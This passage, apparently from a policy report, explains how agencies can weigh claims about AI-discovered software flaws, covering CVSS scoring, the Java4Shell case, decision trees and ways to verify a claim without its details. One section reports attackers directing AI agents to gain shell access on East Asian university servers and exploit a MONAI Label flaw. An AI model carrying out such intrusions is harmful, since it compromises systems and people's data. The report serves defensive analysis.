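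Experts also overestimated the repair. On the day of the October release, Tzadik and colleagues wrote that the patch fixed the problem at its core and eliminated all variants. They had built working exploits and helped to check the patch, so few people were in a better position to know. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that on 19 November PHP patched seven more critical flaws and corrected an incomplete fix from October. Verifying that a patched flaw can no longer be exploited is as hard as verifying that an unpatched one cannot be.

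### Reports that look worse than they are

The opposite error, overstating how serious a flaw is, is much easier to count. It has also become easy to make, because almost anyone can now produce a plausible report. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a journalist with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours. The plugin runs on more than 40,000 sites, and a third party confirmed the flaw within a day.

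Even a correct report, like Otto's, can give the wrong impression of a flaw's impact. To exploit this kind of flaw, an attacker has to trick a logged-in administrator's browser, so they could not simply take over 40,000 sites at once.

Many other reports are wrong. Between July and mid-October, PHP's security team closed about seven reports for every vulnerability it published. Daubois counts reports from all sources, and there was still a backlog of unjudged reports, so this ratio is not an error rate for AI.

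Three of the reviews of Anthropic's findings described earlier give a better idea of how often AI-generated reports are wrong, because they separate false reports from overstated ones.

| Findings reviewed | Who judged them | Not real | Real, but less serious than claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,752 that Mythos rated high or critical (to May 2026) | Reviewers in Anthropic's programme | 9% | 28% |
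| 27 by Mythos that already had CVE numbers (summer 2026) | Echo, using independent scores and maintainers' assessments | None, since all had CVE numbers | 48% |
| 45 sent to curl as vulnerabilities (November 2026) | curl's maintainers | 9% | 80% |

The two 9% figures are not fully comparable, because curl's maintainers put ordinary bugs in the "less serious" group, while Anthropic's reviewers may have counted some of them as not real. The 80% also reflects curl's strict definition of a vulnerability, and most of those 36 reports had been submitted as low severity. None of the samples was random, and all three cover models from one company, which was trying to produce good reports. Reports from people who submit chatbot output without checking it are probably worse.

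Even so, exaggerated reports of real bugs were more common than reports of nonexistent bugs in all three samples. An agency that receives a report from a capable AI system should worry more about whether the bug does what the report claims than about whether it exists.

Automated validation helps mainly with the first of these questions. A program can run the triggering input on several standard builds and discard a report if nothing happens. PHP's team does some of this. It also uses Daybreak Red, a restricted OpenAI service for vulnerability research, to trace a proof of concept through PHP's code, group reports with the same cause and check the claimed impact, though a person still makes every decision. Daubois gives no error rates from before and after the team adopted these tools, so their effect on PHP's reports is hard to measure.

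Most of the curl reports came with an input that reproduced the problem, yet few described a vulnerability. Reproducing a bug rules out imaginary bugs but not harmless ones. To catch overstated reports, the automated system would also have to attempt an exploit against a normal installation. A success would show that the flaw can be exploited, but a failure would leave the agency in roughly the same position as PHP's developers in 2024.

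Some disagreements about impact are about policy, and no test can resolve them. For example, PHP's team does not treat a flaw in PHP's built-in web server as a vulnerability, because its security policy excludes that server. A report of such a flaw could be technically accurate and still not lead to a CVE. Before an agency repeats a claim, it should check whether the maintainer's policy covers that kind of flaw and set-up.

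False alarms also make it more likely that experts will miss a serious flaw. According to Daubois, ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug. The few people who can do this work for PHP are also among those who might recognise that an old, neglected bug is exploitable.

### When attacks settle the question

Real attacks sometimes prove that a flaw can be exploited. CISA keeps a public catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and sets a deadline for federal agencies to deal with each one. An entry is stronger evidence than a severity score because it is based on what attackers have done rather than what they could do. But CISA counts attempts as "active exploitation", so agencies would still need to check whether an attack succeeded.

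On 23 November 2026, CISA added a flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source tool for labelling medical images, to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies until 26 November to act (Constantin, 2026, *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*). Amazon had published its account of the attack three days before the listing.

The evidence was unusually good because the attacker had carelessly left a server open to the internet with no login. Amazon's investigators found it on 10 September. The attacker was using it to run a team of AI agents, and the investigators could read the instructions and everything the agents had done. The attacker had given the agents a list of university servers in East Asia and told them to "obtain shell access", which means the ability to run commands on a machine.

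Most of the campaign failed. The agents spent 16 hours on one university's database without success, and tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords on another server. On a server running MONAI Label, they found that the tool's upload feature let them write files where they should not have been able to. They went from first exploring the application to writing files in about 11 minutes, and ended up with full control of the machine.

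With PHP, the slow part was turning a memory error into control, and a flaw like MONAI Label's largely avoids that stage. An attacker who can write files to forbidden places already has considerable control and doesn't have to work out a memory layout. An agency can therefore expect exploits for this kind of flaw much sooner. It could conclude this from a private summary that names only the type of flaw.

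The attack proved that someone could exploit the flaw on a real system, but not how many hospitals or universities were at risk. It was less certain that the agents had found a new flaw. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, calls it only an "apparent" zero-day. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists or before the maintainer knows about it. Amazon had moderate confidence that the attacker was linked to China.

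The flaw entered the catalogue more than ten weeks after Amazon discovered the server. Even then, a patch may not have been available. None existed when The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reported the attack. Unless one was released within days, federal agencies would have had to restrict access to the tool or stop using it to meet the deadline.

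Proof of this kind arrives too late for most of the decisions that agencies face when a company announces a secret flaw. If disclosure goes well, there may never be an attack to record. In the PHP case, an agency that waited for an attack would have had no proof until 17 October 2026, the date of the attempt that Amazon recorded. PHP's maintainers had by then known for over two months that the flaw was exploitable.

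## Scoring severity when facts are missing

Agencies often have to rate a flaw's severity before anyone has finished testing it, and most of them quote a CVSS score. The score looks just as exact when the scorer had to guess some of the facts behind it, so an agency needs to know how much a wrong guess could change it.

### How the score works

FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains CVSS. It released version 4.0 in 2023, but many organisations still use version 3.1, and Oracle states in its advisories that it is one of them. A base score in version 3.1 has eight inputs, and the scorer chooses each from a short list. Seven of them have these values:

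| Input | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Where the attacker has to be | Any network 0.85, a neighbouring network 0.62, on the machine 0.55, in physical contact with it 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What kind of account the attacker needs | None 0.85, ordinary 0.62, administrator 0.27 |
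| User interaction (UI) | Whether someone else has to do something, such as open a file | No 0.85, yes 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) | How much the attacker can read, alter and disrupt | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 (for each of the three) |

The eighth input, scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable program, which raises the score. If it does not spread, the formula is:

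Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

A flaw with no impact scores 0. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or more as critical.

Suppose an attacker can use a flaw over a network, without a login or anyone's help, to take full control of a program. The impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.873. If attack complexity is low, the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.887. The sum is 9.760, which rounds up to a score of 9.8. If attack complexity is high, 0.44 replaces 0.77, which lowers the exploitability to 2.221 and the score to 8.1.

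If the attacker can only crash the program, confidentiality and integrity are both 0 and the impact subscore falls to 3.595. The overall score is 7.5 if attack complexity is low and 5.9 if it is high.

An agency may know that a flaw can be exploited without logging in, but not how hard it is to exploit or whether it allows more than a crash. The agency can then justify only a range of scores, from 5.9 (medium) to 9.8 (critical). If it also doesn't know whether the attacker needs to log in, the low end drops to 4.4.

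Real advisories contain scores from several parts of this range. CIRCL's *Recent bundles* lists two flaws in Ivanti Endpoint Manager Mobile, a product for managing company phones. Both score 9.8 on exactly the inputs above. Oracle gave 7.5 to a flaw in one of its telecommunications products. An attacker could use that flaw to alter or delete all of the product's data, but not to read it or stop the program. A flaw that could only crash the same product would also score 7.5, because the formula gives the three kinds of damage equal weight. Operators would probably not see the two flaws as equally serious.

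Version 3.1 has an optional adjustment for doubtful reports, called report confidence. If nobody has confirmed a report, the scorer can multiply the base score by 0.92, which turns a 9.8 into a 9.1. This is a poor way to express doubt, because the flaw is either real and as severe as reported or something else, and 9.1 describes neither case. FIRST dropped the adjustment in version 4.0.

### Was the Java flaw high or critical?

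On 17 November 2026 Oracle released a patch for CVE-2026-114938, which Calif found and named Java4Shell. The flaw is in the part of Java that decodes Base64, a common way of writing data as plain text. Java uses a faster version of this decoder on some recent processors, and malformed text could make that version write past the end of the memory set aside for the result.

Oracle scored the flaw 8.1, which is high but not critical. CISA's alert that evening called it critical, according to The Hacker News. *Kritisk sårbarhet i Oracle Java* (CERT-SE, 2026), an advisory from Sweden's national response team, also calls it critical in its headline and gives the score as 8.1. Wiz's *CVE-2026-114938 OpenJDK RCE (Java4Shell)* (Schwartz and Bar, 2026) calls it critical too, but gives a score of 9.2.

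Intruder's *CVE-2026-114938* (2026), a page by another security firm, reproduces the published inputs behind Oracle's score from the public vulnerability record. They describe an attack over a network that needs no login and no help from a user, does high damage of all three kinds, and has high attack complexity. These inputs gave 8.1 in the worked example. Oracle therefore agreed that an attacker could take full control, and kept the score below critical only because it judged the attack to be difficult.

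The 9.2 comes from version 4.0. Calif's *Java4Shell* (2026) gives that score and names the version, though many news reports left the version out. Version 4.0 replaces the formula with a table of scores that experts helped to rank, and attack complexity counts for much less in it. For a network flaw that needs no login and does no damage beyond the program itself, the two versions compare as follows:

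| What the attacker can do | Attack complexity | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take full control | Low | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Take full control | High | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| Only crash the program | Low | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Only crash the program | High | 5.9 | 8.2 |

Oracle and Calif could therefore have agreed on every fact about the flaw and still have published different scores, 8.1 and 9.2. Condon (2026), in *Java4Shell CVE-2026-114938*, an analysis for VulnCheck, calls the flaw high-severity, "or critical if you're using CVSS v4". Switching to version 4.0 would also narrow an agency's range of possible scores for a partly known flaw from 5.9–9.8 to 8.2–9.3, even if the agency had learned nothing new.

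CISA and CERT-SE may have used "critical" in its everyday sense. But operators often set patching deadlines by severity band, so an agency that uses the word next to a score of 8.1 should say which meaning it intends.

### What Calif claimed

Calif wrote that its researcher Quang Luong found the flaw in an hour and built the first working exploit in two more, with AI costs under $200. Luong was using OpenAI's Codex, according to *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026). In the weeks before the patch, Calif built exploits that ran commands without a login on default installations of six widely used products, including Jira, Jenkins and the login system Keycloak. On five others, such as Elasticsearch, the attacker needed an account.

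Nobody outside Calif can easily check the time and cost figures, and both leave out preparation. Calif had already built tools and strategies for its AI agents, and Luong had recently learned a related technique while attacking a phone. The figures may be accurate for a prepared specialist team, but they don't show that a beginner with $200 could do the same.

Calif also stated that there is no universal exploit, because each application uses Base64 differently and may need different steps. This supports Oracle's choice of high attack complexity. Under the version 3.1 rules, scorers choose "high" if the attacker has to prepare for a particular target or overcome advanced defences. The number of hours an expert would need isn't a criterion, so Calif's two hours and Oracle's "difficult to exploit" are compatible.

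A single score also can't reflect differences between products in whether an attacker needs an account. With Oracle's other inputs, the flaw scores 8.1 on a product where the attacker needs no login and 7.5 on one where they need an ordinary account. Under CVSS guidance, scorers assume a reasonable worst case for a flaw in shared software such as Java, so 8.1 is the right score for Java as a whole but too high for some of the products that contain it.

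### What outside tests reproduced

Outsiders had very little to test before the patch came out on 17 November. Details had leaked early, and Endor Labs' *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)*, written that day, set out what was known. The CVE number existed, but its public record was still empty. No vendor had named the faulty component, and Oracle had not said whether the flaw was among the 11 Java fixes it was about to publish. The score of 9.2 was already circulating, but no vendor had confirmed it or the claim about the flaw.

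Once the patch and Calif's write-up were public, other firms reproduced part of the claim within hours. Condon reports that VulnCheck reproduced the flaw on an affected Intel processor and found it trivial to crash Java if an attacker can find a way to send text to the vulnerable decoder. One malformed message usually did nothing, but a burst reliably crashed the service. Running commands was much harder because the attacker also needs a way to learn where things are in the target's memory, which varies by application. Condon expected attackers to find "narrow but functional paths" in specific applications rather than a method that works everywhere.

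*Java Vulnerability Eyed Across Industry* (gHale, 2026) reports that another firm, Miggo, also confirmed that the flaw can crash Java, but cited other researchers' reports for remote code execution. Schwartz and Bar wrote that Wiz had proved remote exploitation feasible against Jenkins, Confluence and Tomcat. VulnCheck announced that its paying customers could get a full remote code execution exploit from 6 p.m. that day.

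The crash is therefore very well established. The evidence for remote code execution is good but harder to check. Three firms that sell security services reported it or offered an exploit for it. Calif published only code that triggers the flaw, and withheld its working exploits to give people time to update. An agency using only public material could confirm the score of 7.5 or 5.9 for a crash. To accept the 8.1 for remote code execution, it would have to trust the firms' claims or ask for a demonstration.

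The history in CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) shows how much the missing fact can matter. On 9 June a user of Temurin, a free version of Java, publicly reported unexplained crashes. A developer traced them to this flaw on 8 September, and Calif reported it to Oracle as a security problem on 24 October. The public evidence about the flaw's impact changed between June and November, although the code stayed the same. Anyone scoring the flaw from the June report would have had evidence only of crashes, so the highest defensible score would have been 7.5, and only if an outsider could cause the crashes over a network.

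Most specialists who commented in November expected exploitation to be hard. Intruder pointed out that an attacker has to tailor the exploit to the target and that delays on a real network can spoil it. It considered targeted attacks more likely than mass ones. *Critical Java vulnerability could help hackers compromise many popular applications* (Geller, 2026) calls the flaw "critical" in its headline but reports similar caution from researchers. Gal Elbaz of the security firm Oligo, quoted by Otto, agreed that exploitation would not be straightforward but called the barriers "clearly surmountable".

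The first two weeks fit this picture. *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that attempts had begun by 19 November but nobody had confirmed a successful attack. CrowdSec, which collects attack reports from its users' servers, refined its detection rule on 24 November. Over the next five days, it received one match from about 16,000 installations, from a Microsoft address it considers safe. This is weak evidence about how hard the flaw is to exploit, since many operators had patched by then and a careful attacker might not trigger the rule.

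### Why trained scorers disagree

Experts can also disagree about a score when they have the same information. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score descriptions of common kinds of vulnerability. They chose different values for several inputs. When 59 of them later scored the same vulnerabilities again, 68% gave different severity ratings. Most still considered CVSS useful.

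The participants worked from short written descriptions, and a scorer who could examine the program might be more consistent. But an agency with a private summary is in much the same position as the participants. The agency's range of 5.9 to 9.8 assumes it has classified the known facts correctly, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

Vendors also revise their scores. Oracle (2026) changed the scores of two flaws nine days after it published its July update. This is good practice, but an operator who sorted the whole list on the first day might have missed the changes.

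The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the National Vulnerability Database, used to give most flaws its own severity score, even if they already had one. It fell far behind in 2024 as the number of reports grew. In April 2026 NIST announced that it would concentrate on flaws that attackers are known to use and on software that the federal government uses or considers critical. It also stopped routinely scoring flaws that had already been scored by the organisation that registered them.

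A score in a public database may be the vendor's own. Intruder's copy of the record for the Java flaw showed that the database's analysis was still under way, and the only score listed was Oracle's 8.1. Oracle knows the code better than anyone, but it has a commercial interest in a lower score, as Calif has in a higher one. An agency that quotes a score should state who produced it and which version of the scoring system they used.

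Even accurate severity scores may not help operators much in deciding which fixes to install first. Of the 673 fixes in Oracle's September update, 607 scored 7.0 or more, including 104 that scored 9.0 or more, according to Security NEXT's *Oracle、月例セキュリティアップデートを公開* (2026). A high share is expected because Oracle reserves these monthly updates for its more important fixes. But an operator with 607 high or critical fixes to install needs another way to decide where to start.

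### Deciding without a complete score

CISA also uses a method that produces a decision instead of a number. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it with CISA, under the name Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). The analyst answers four questions and follows the answers through a decision tree:

- Exploitation: is there no sign of it, a public proof of concept, or an active attack?
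- Automatable: could attackers reliably automate the steps from finding a target to exploiting it?
- Technical impact: would the attacker gain total control, or only partial control? A crash counts as partial.
- Mission and well-being: how much do essential services and people's safety depend on the software (low, medium or high)?

The tree has four outcomes. "Track" means patching on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" means patching sooner than normal and telling supervisors, and "Act" means patching as soon as possible and involving senior leaders.

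"Unknown" is not an available answer to any question in CISA's decision tree. If an analyst has searched and found no exploit, the answer to the exploitation question is "none". For flaws that allow remote code execution, CISA's guidance is to assume that attackers can automate the attack unless there is reason to think otherwise. Missing evidence therefore lowers the urgency on the exploitation question and raises it on the automation question.

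An analyst can also try every plausible answer and see whether the decision changes. On the evening of 17 November, the Java flaw had a public proof of concept and no known attacks. For an organisation whose essential services depend on Java, the tree gives these results:

| | Attackers can automate it | They cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Total control | Attend | Attend |
| Partial control (such as a crash) | Attend | Track* |

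In three of the four combinations, the organisation should patch sooner than usual. The exception is a flaw that only causes crashes, which attackers can't automate. The organisation can make this decision without settling the dispute over 8.1 and 9.2. Under CVSS 3.1, the same two kinds of uncertainty left a gap of almost four points.

The method works less well before publication. A day earlier there was no public proof of concept, so the answer to the exploitation question would have been "none". The method could have placed the same organisation anywhere from Track to Attend, depending on the two missing facts. The question concerns public exploits, so a successful private demonstration to agency staff would not change the answer. An agency that has seen one should still count it, because it shows what an attacker could soon do.

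CISA's alert told organisations to patch immediately, which is closer to Act than to Attend. In the tree, Act is normally for flaws that attackers are already using, but CISA had no evidence of attacks at the time. CISA may have expected attacks soon or wanted one simple instruction for a very large audience. gHale reports that the alert also told organisations to start with internet-facing systems and suggested temporary measures for those that could not patch.

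### How dangerous AI-found flaws usually are

When an agency knows almost nothing about a flaw, it can start from how severe similar flaws have been. The most useful figures so far come from Google's threat intelligence group, which published them on 30 September 2026. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 50% of the published vulnerabilities that Google identified as probably found by AI allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others.

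An agency that hears only that AI has found a new flaw might therefore start with about even odds that the flaw allows remote code execution. The upper half of the 5.9–9.8 range would then be about as likely as the lower half.

However, several kinds of selection affect the 50%. Google thinks its severity ratings for these flaws largely reflect researchers' choice to point AI agents at critical infrastructure instead of running broad scans. People who search important, exposed software will find more dangerous flaws whatever tools they use. Google also warned that public data undercounts AI-found vulnerabilities. Researchers may be more likely to credit an AI for an impressive discovery than for a dull one, which would raise the percentage further.

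The 50% figure is almost certainly too high for unfiltered output from an AI scanner, such as the reports curl's maintainers received in November. It is probably too low for a flaw that a company has chosen to announce to the press, because companies rarely hold press briefings about minor flaws. The agency should adjust the starting odds according to how the claim reached it.

Google's own risk ratings, which are not CVSS scores, are less alarming. Google rated 58% of the probable AI finds as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of the rest. That leaves about 3% of each group above medium, so the probable AI finds were no more likely to receive a higher rating.

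Attackers also use very few of the flaws that people publish. Google counted an average of 18 newly exploited vulnerabilities a month in 2026, while monthly disclosures rose from about 5,000 in January to more than 10,000 in August. That is roughly two to four exploited flaws per thousand published, although Google can count only exploitation that someone notices. A flaw in software as common as Java is much more attractive to attackers than the average flaw, so an agency should not apply this rate to it directly. The rate is more useful for checking claims that thousands of new flaws will lead to thousands of attacks.

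### Use and exposure

A CVSS base score does not include the number of affected systems, so a flaw in a program with ten users can score 9.8. Announcements usually cite the software's popularity instead, such as the 70% of websites that run PHP. Calif wrote that Java powers 90% of Fortune 500 companies, a figure it took from IBM, and the headline of Greig's report described the bug as "touching most of the Fortune 500".

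Both figures measure use. Exposure is the number of systems an attacker could exploit, and for the Java flaw CrowdSec lists three main conditions that must all hold. The system must run an unpatched version of Java 17 or later, or of one older special edition. It must have a server processor from Intel's Ice Lake generation or later, or from AMD's Zen 4 or later. The application must also decode Base64 text from an outside source. The flaw does not affect ordinary installations of Java 8 and 11 or servers with ARM processors.

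Suppose a company runs 1,000 Java servers, and 600 of them have an affected version. If half of those 600 also have an affected processor, and a third of the resulting 300 decode text from strangers, only 100 servers are exposed. A company with no exposed servers would still count towards the 90%.

Nobody has published values for all three shares, and guesses can be too high or too low. The processor requirement may exclude fewer systems than it seems to, since the affected types include many of the standard machines that customers rent from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to CrowdSec. Many products also contain their own copy of Java. CISA warned that these copies may not appear in an organisation's software inventory, so a company could be exposed without knowing that it uses Java.

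Internet scans can also miss vulnerable programs. Calif reports that another researcher built an exploit for Java programs that connect to a malicious server. Such a program can be vulnerable even if it accepts no connections from outside, so a scan would never find it.

The 70% figure for PHP has the same weakness. It was only an upper limit on the share of websites at risk, because exposure also depended on the PHP version and server set-up.

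An agency can still use such figures if it describes them correctly. On 17 November it could have said that most large companies use Java, that only some of their systems were vulnerable, and that nobody yet knew how many. It could also have published the list of affected versions and processors so operators could count their own exposed systems.

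## Testing a claim without being given the details

An agency that has only an announcement can ask the developer for evidence that keeps the flaw secret, or it can look for the flaw itself. The five available methods require anywhere from almost no effort to days of computing, and none can test all six claims that an announcement usually makes.

### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common choice, the fingerprint is 64 characters long, and changing a single comma in the document produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the fingerprint to the document, or to create two documents with the same fingerprint. A developer can publish the fingerprint on the day of the announcement and the report months later. Anyone can then compute the report's fingerprint and check that it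 matches the published one.

A match shows that the report existed when its fingerprint was made, but not that the report is correct. A developer could commit to a hundred guesses and later publish only the ten that turned out to be right. An agency should therefore ask how many commitments the developer has made and what happened to each one it hasn't revealed.

Small mistakes can spoil the method. If the secret document contains only a line number in a program of a million lines, an outsider can hash every possible line number in about a second and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the document prevents this. Both sides also need to agree on exactly what goes into the hash. Google's quantum computing group published different hashes in two versions of *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), although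 the secret designs had not changed. The group explains that it had switched from hashing a processed form of each design to hashing the file itself.

The date is only as reliable as the place where the fingerprint appears, because a company can edit its own website. *Zer0n* (2026) proposes tying an AI system's vulnerability findings to a public blockchain, which would make the record hard to alter afterwards but would not show whether the findings are true.

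Commitments take almost no effort to make, and Anthropic has published thousands of them. But an agency that had to decide in April whether to believe the Mythos announcement could not learn anything from a report that Anthropic would not reveal until months later. Commitments mainly help by giving a developer who expects to reveal its reports a reason not to exaggerate in them.

### Committing first and sampling later

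A developer with thousands of secret reports can let an agency check a few of them:

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of every report that it includes in its total.
2. The agency picks some of the fingerprints at random, say 60.
3. The developer opens those 60 reports to the agency and keeps the rest closed.
4. Agency staff check that each report matches its fingerprint, and then try to reproduce the flaw.

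Suppose 54 of the 60 turn out to be valid, or 90%. The agency may have been lucky or unlucky in its draw, so it needs a range. A standard formula for a 95% confidence interval, where p is the share in the sample and n is the sample size, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For p = 0.9 and n = 60, this gives (0.932 ± 0.082) ÷ 1.064, or about 80% to 95%. If the developer had claimed 5,000 valid vulnerabilities from 5,000 reports, the agency could say the true number was probably between 4,000 and 4,750.

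If all 60 are valid, the agency can be about 95% confident that no more than 5% of the collection is invalid. If 5% were invalid, the chance of drawing 60 valid reports in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, and a higher failure rate would make it even lower. A sample of 60 supports nearly the same conclusion about a collection of 40,000 reports as about one of 1,000.

All of this depends on the agency choosing which reports to check. If half of the 5,000 reports were wrong and the developer picked 60 it had already confirmed, all 60 would pass. An agency that treated them as a random sample would conclude that at least 95% of the collection was valid. In a random sample of 60, all the reports would pass only about once in a billion billion attempts. Anthropic's April review of 198 reports was open to this problem.

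A developer can also influence the sample. It might decline to open six of the 60 reports because they are too sensitive. The agency should count those refusals as failures, which brings the estimate back to 80% to 95% even if the other 54 are valid. Ignoring them would give the developer a perfect score. The developer could also manipulate the sample if the two sides agreed to let a computer derive it from the fingerprints. Before publishing anything, it could change a comma in one report, get a new set of fingerprints and look at the new sample. If 10% of the reports were wrong, it would need about 560 tries on average to get a flawless sample, which takes a computer very little time. The agency should therefore draw the numbers itself after the list is final.

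Sampling is bad at finding duplicates. Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries in November, of which about 1,650 were marked as duplicates. Suppose nobody had marked them and each was a copy of a different entry. A random sample of 60 would have only about one chance in ten of containing both entries in any pair, so an agency could easily accept a total of 7,349 when there were only about 5,700 separate flaws, which is 29% too high. To find the duplicates, it would have to ask the developer to compare all the reports with each other. A random sample also includes few flaws of any rare kind. If 5% of reports are rated critical, a sample of 60 contains about three of them, so an agency that cares mostly about critical flaws should draw a separate sample of those.

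The agency does receive the details of 60 flaws, only 1.2% of a collection of 5,000, and has to protect them because many are probably unfixed. The larger burden is the work of checking them, which would take one specialist about three months at a day per report. No agency appears to have tried this method on an AI developer's findings, although Anthropic's ledger already provides the first step for the findings it lists.

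### A blind demonstration

For a single flaw, an agency can ask to see an attack that exploits it. Companies that pay outsiders for bug reports already accept a weak version of this demonstration. In *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors*, Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2023) describe how a researcher records a video of the target machine doing something that should be impossible, such as launching the calculator. They point out that anyone can manipulate a video, and that it cannot show which software the machine was running.

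An agency avoids both problems by setting up the test machine itself. Its staff install the current version of the program from the official source, with ordinary settings and every available update. They then put a long random string in a file that no visitor should be able to read. The developer attacks the machine over a network from its own computer and reads the string back to the staff. Nobody could guess the string, and merely crashing the program would not reveal it.

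The test should match the claim. Reading the string shows that an attacker can steal data. To show that an attacker can alter data, the developer should replace the string with a phrase the agency chooses on the spot. To show remote code execution, the developer should make the machine run a harmless command the agency names during the test. *Antiproof* (2026) calls this kind of evidence a proof of exploitability, meaning an end-to-end test of what an attacker can do to a deployed system.

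The agency cannot be sure that the developer used the flaw it announced. An old flaw in another program on the machine might also have worked, which is why the machine's software needs to be up to date. Once a patch exists, the agency can install it and ask the developer to repeat the attack. If the attack still works, either the developer used a different flaw or the patch is incomplete. The agency also learns little about other set-ups unless it builds several machines with different settings, preferably including one whose settings the developer doesn't know in advance.

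Whether the demonstration is blind depends on what the agency records. A full recording of the network traffic would contain everything the attacker sent, including the input that triggers the flaw. Encrypting the connection would not help the developer much, because the agency controls the server and can read the messages once they are decrypted. Skilled staff could replay the recording on another machine and study what happens, which would move the agency from level 2 to level 4. Even if the agency couldn't read the messages, their number, size and timing would show whether the attack takes one request or thousands. Crash logs and copies of the machine's memory can reveal as much as a full traffic recording.

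A developer who wants to keep the input secret must therefore trust the agency not to record it, or agree with the agency on a neutral laboratory to host the machine. The laboratory would release only the result and then wipe the disk. The developer cannot host the machine, because it could then read the string from the disk. The developer would still have to trust the laboratory not to record the input.

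Testing a claim this way might take a few days of staff time for a common program such as PHP. It would take much longer for hospital or factory equipment that the agency first has to obtain. Agencies seldom publish such tests, so it is hard to tell how often they happen.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. Suppose Anna has found a tiny figure in a large, crowded picture, and Ben doesn't believe her. Anna cuts a small hole in a sheet of cardboard several times the size of the picture, then lays the sheet over the picture so that the figure shows through the hole. Ben can see the figure but can't tell where in the picture it is, because he doesn't know how the picture lies under the cardboard.

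For software, a mathematical proof replaces the cardboard. The finder's computer runs the program on the secret input and records each step. It then produces a proof that every step followed the processor's rules and that the run reached a state that should be impossible, such as one user receiving another user's password. Whoever checks the proof knows the program, the type of violation and usually a limit on the number of steps, but never sees the input.

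The US defence research agency DARPA has paid for much of this work. Trail of Bits' *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2020) announced a four-year effort under one of its programmes to produce software for such proofs. Another team with DARPA funding, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, proved three old, already patched flaws in real programs:

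| Program | Size (machine instructions) | Steps in the proved run | Time for the proof | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter | 3,000 | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg, a video program | 24,000 | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 340,000 | 1,300,000 | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

The researchers used a machine with 128 processor cores and two terabytes of memory. The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, which let attackers read passwords and keys from servers' memory in 2014. The proof revealed an upper limit on the run's length and the types of instruction involved in the leak, but not the kind of request that caused it.

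Cuéllar and colleagues had to divide FFmpeg into parts by hand and label the sensitive data in OpenSSL to make the proofs manageable. Such preparation can hint at where a flaw is. The FFmpeg proof concerned a module that runs the video decoder, and an attacker who saw a proof like that for an unpatched flaw would know where to start looking. The proofs are also interactive, which means the checker has to take part, so ten agencies would probably need ten sessions.

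Green and colleagues worked on compiled programs for a small processor common in low-power devices, using hacking exercises in which a secret input opens a smart lock. The runs lasted between 2,392 and 50,823 processor cycles. Seven of the nine proofs they list took less than 90 seconds to produce, and the slowest took about 13 minutes. The proof files were large, from 269 megabytes to six gigabytes, but anyone can check one without contacting the finder. The exercises also included defences that an attacker has to get around, so these proofs come closer to showing that a flaw can be exploited than a proof of a memory error does.

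Their system handled 216 instructions a second. At that rate, it would take more than seven weeks to process a billion instructions, which a modern processor can execute in about a second.

Green and colleagues also describe a problem similar to the sampling one. Many systems place data at unpredictable addresses, so an exploit may work only when the addresses suit it. A finder that generates the proof alone can keep trying until the addresses are favourable, and the proof then shows only that some favourable arrangement exists. An agency should insist on picking the random values itself, so that the proof shows the exploit works on average. It also has to read the statement being proved carefully, because a valid proof of a badly chosen statement may mean nothing. Such proofs can't cover some flaws at all, including those that depend on the physical behaviour of memory chips. The Java flaw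 of November 2026 affected only certain recent processors, so a proof would have to model those processors correctly.

Newer tools allow much longer runs. A zero-knowledge virtual machine is a simulated computer that can prove what it did, so a researcher can write the test as an ordinary program. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes proving that a secret series of transactions would drain funds from a blockchain program. Blockchains suit this method because the simulated computer follows the same published rules as the real network, so an attack that works in the proof would also work in reality. A web server is much harder to reproduce because its behavior depends on its operating system, settings and timing.

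### Google's secret quantum circuits

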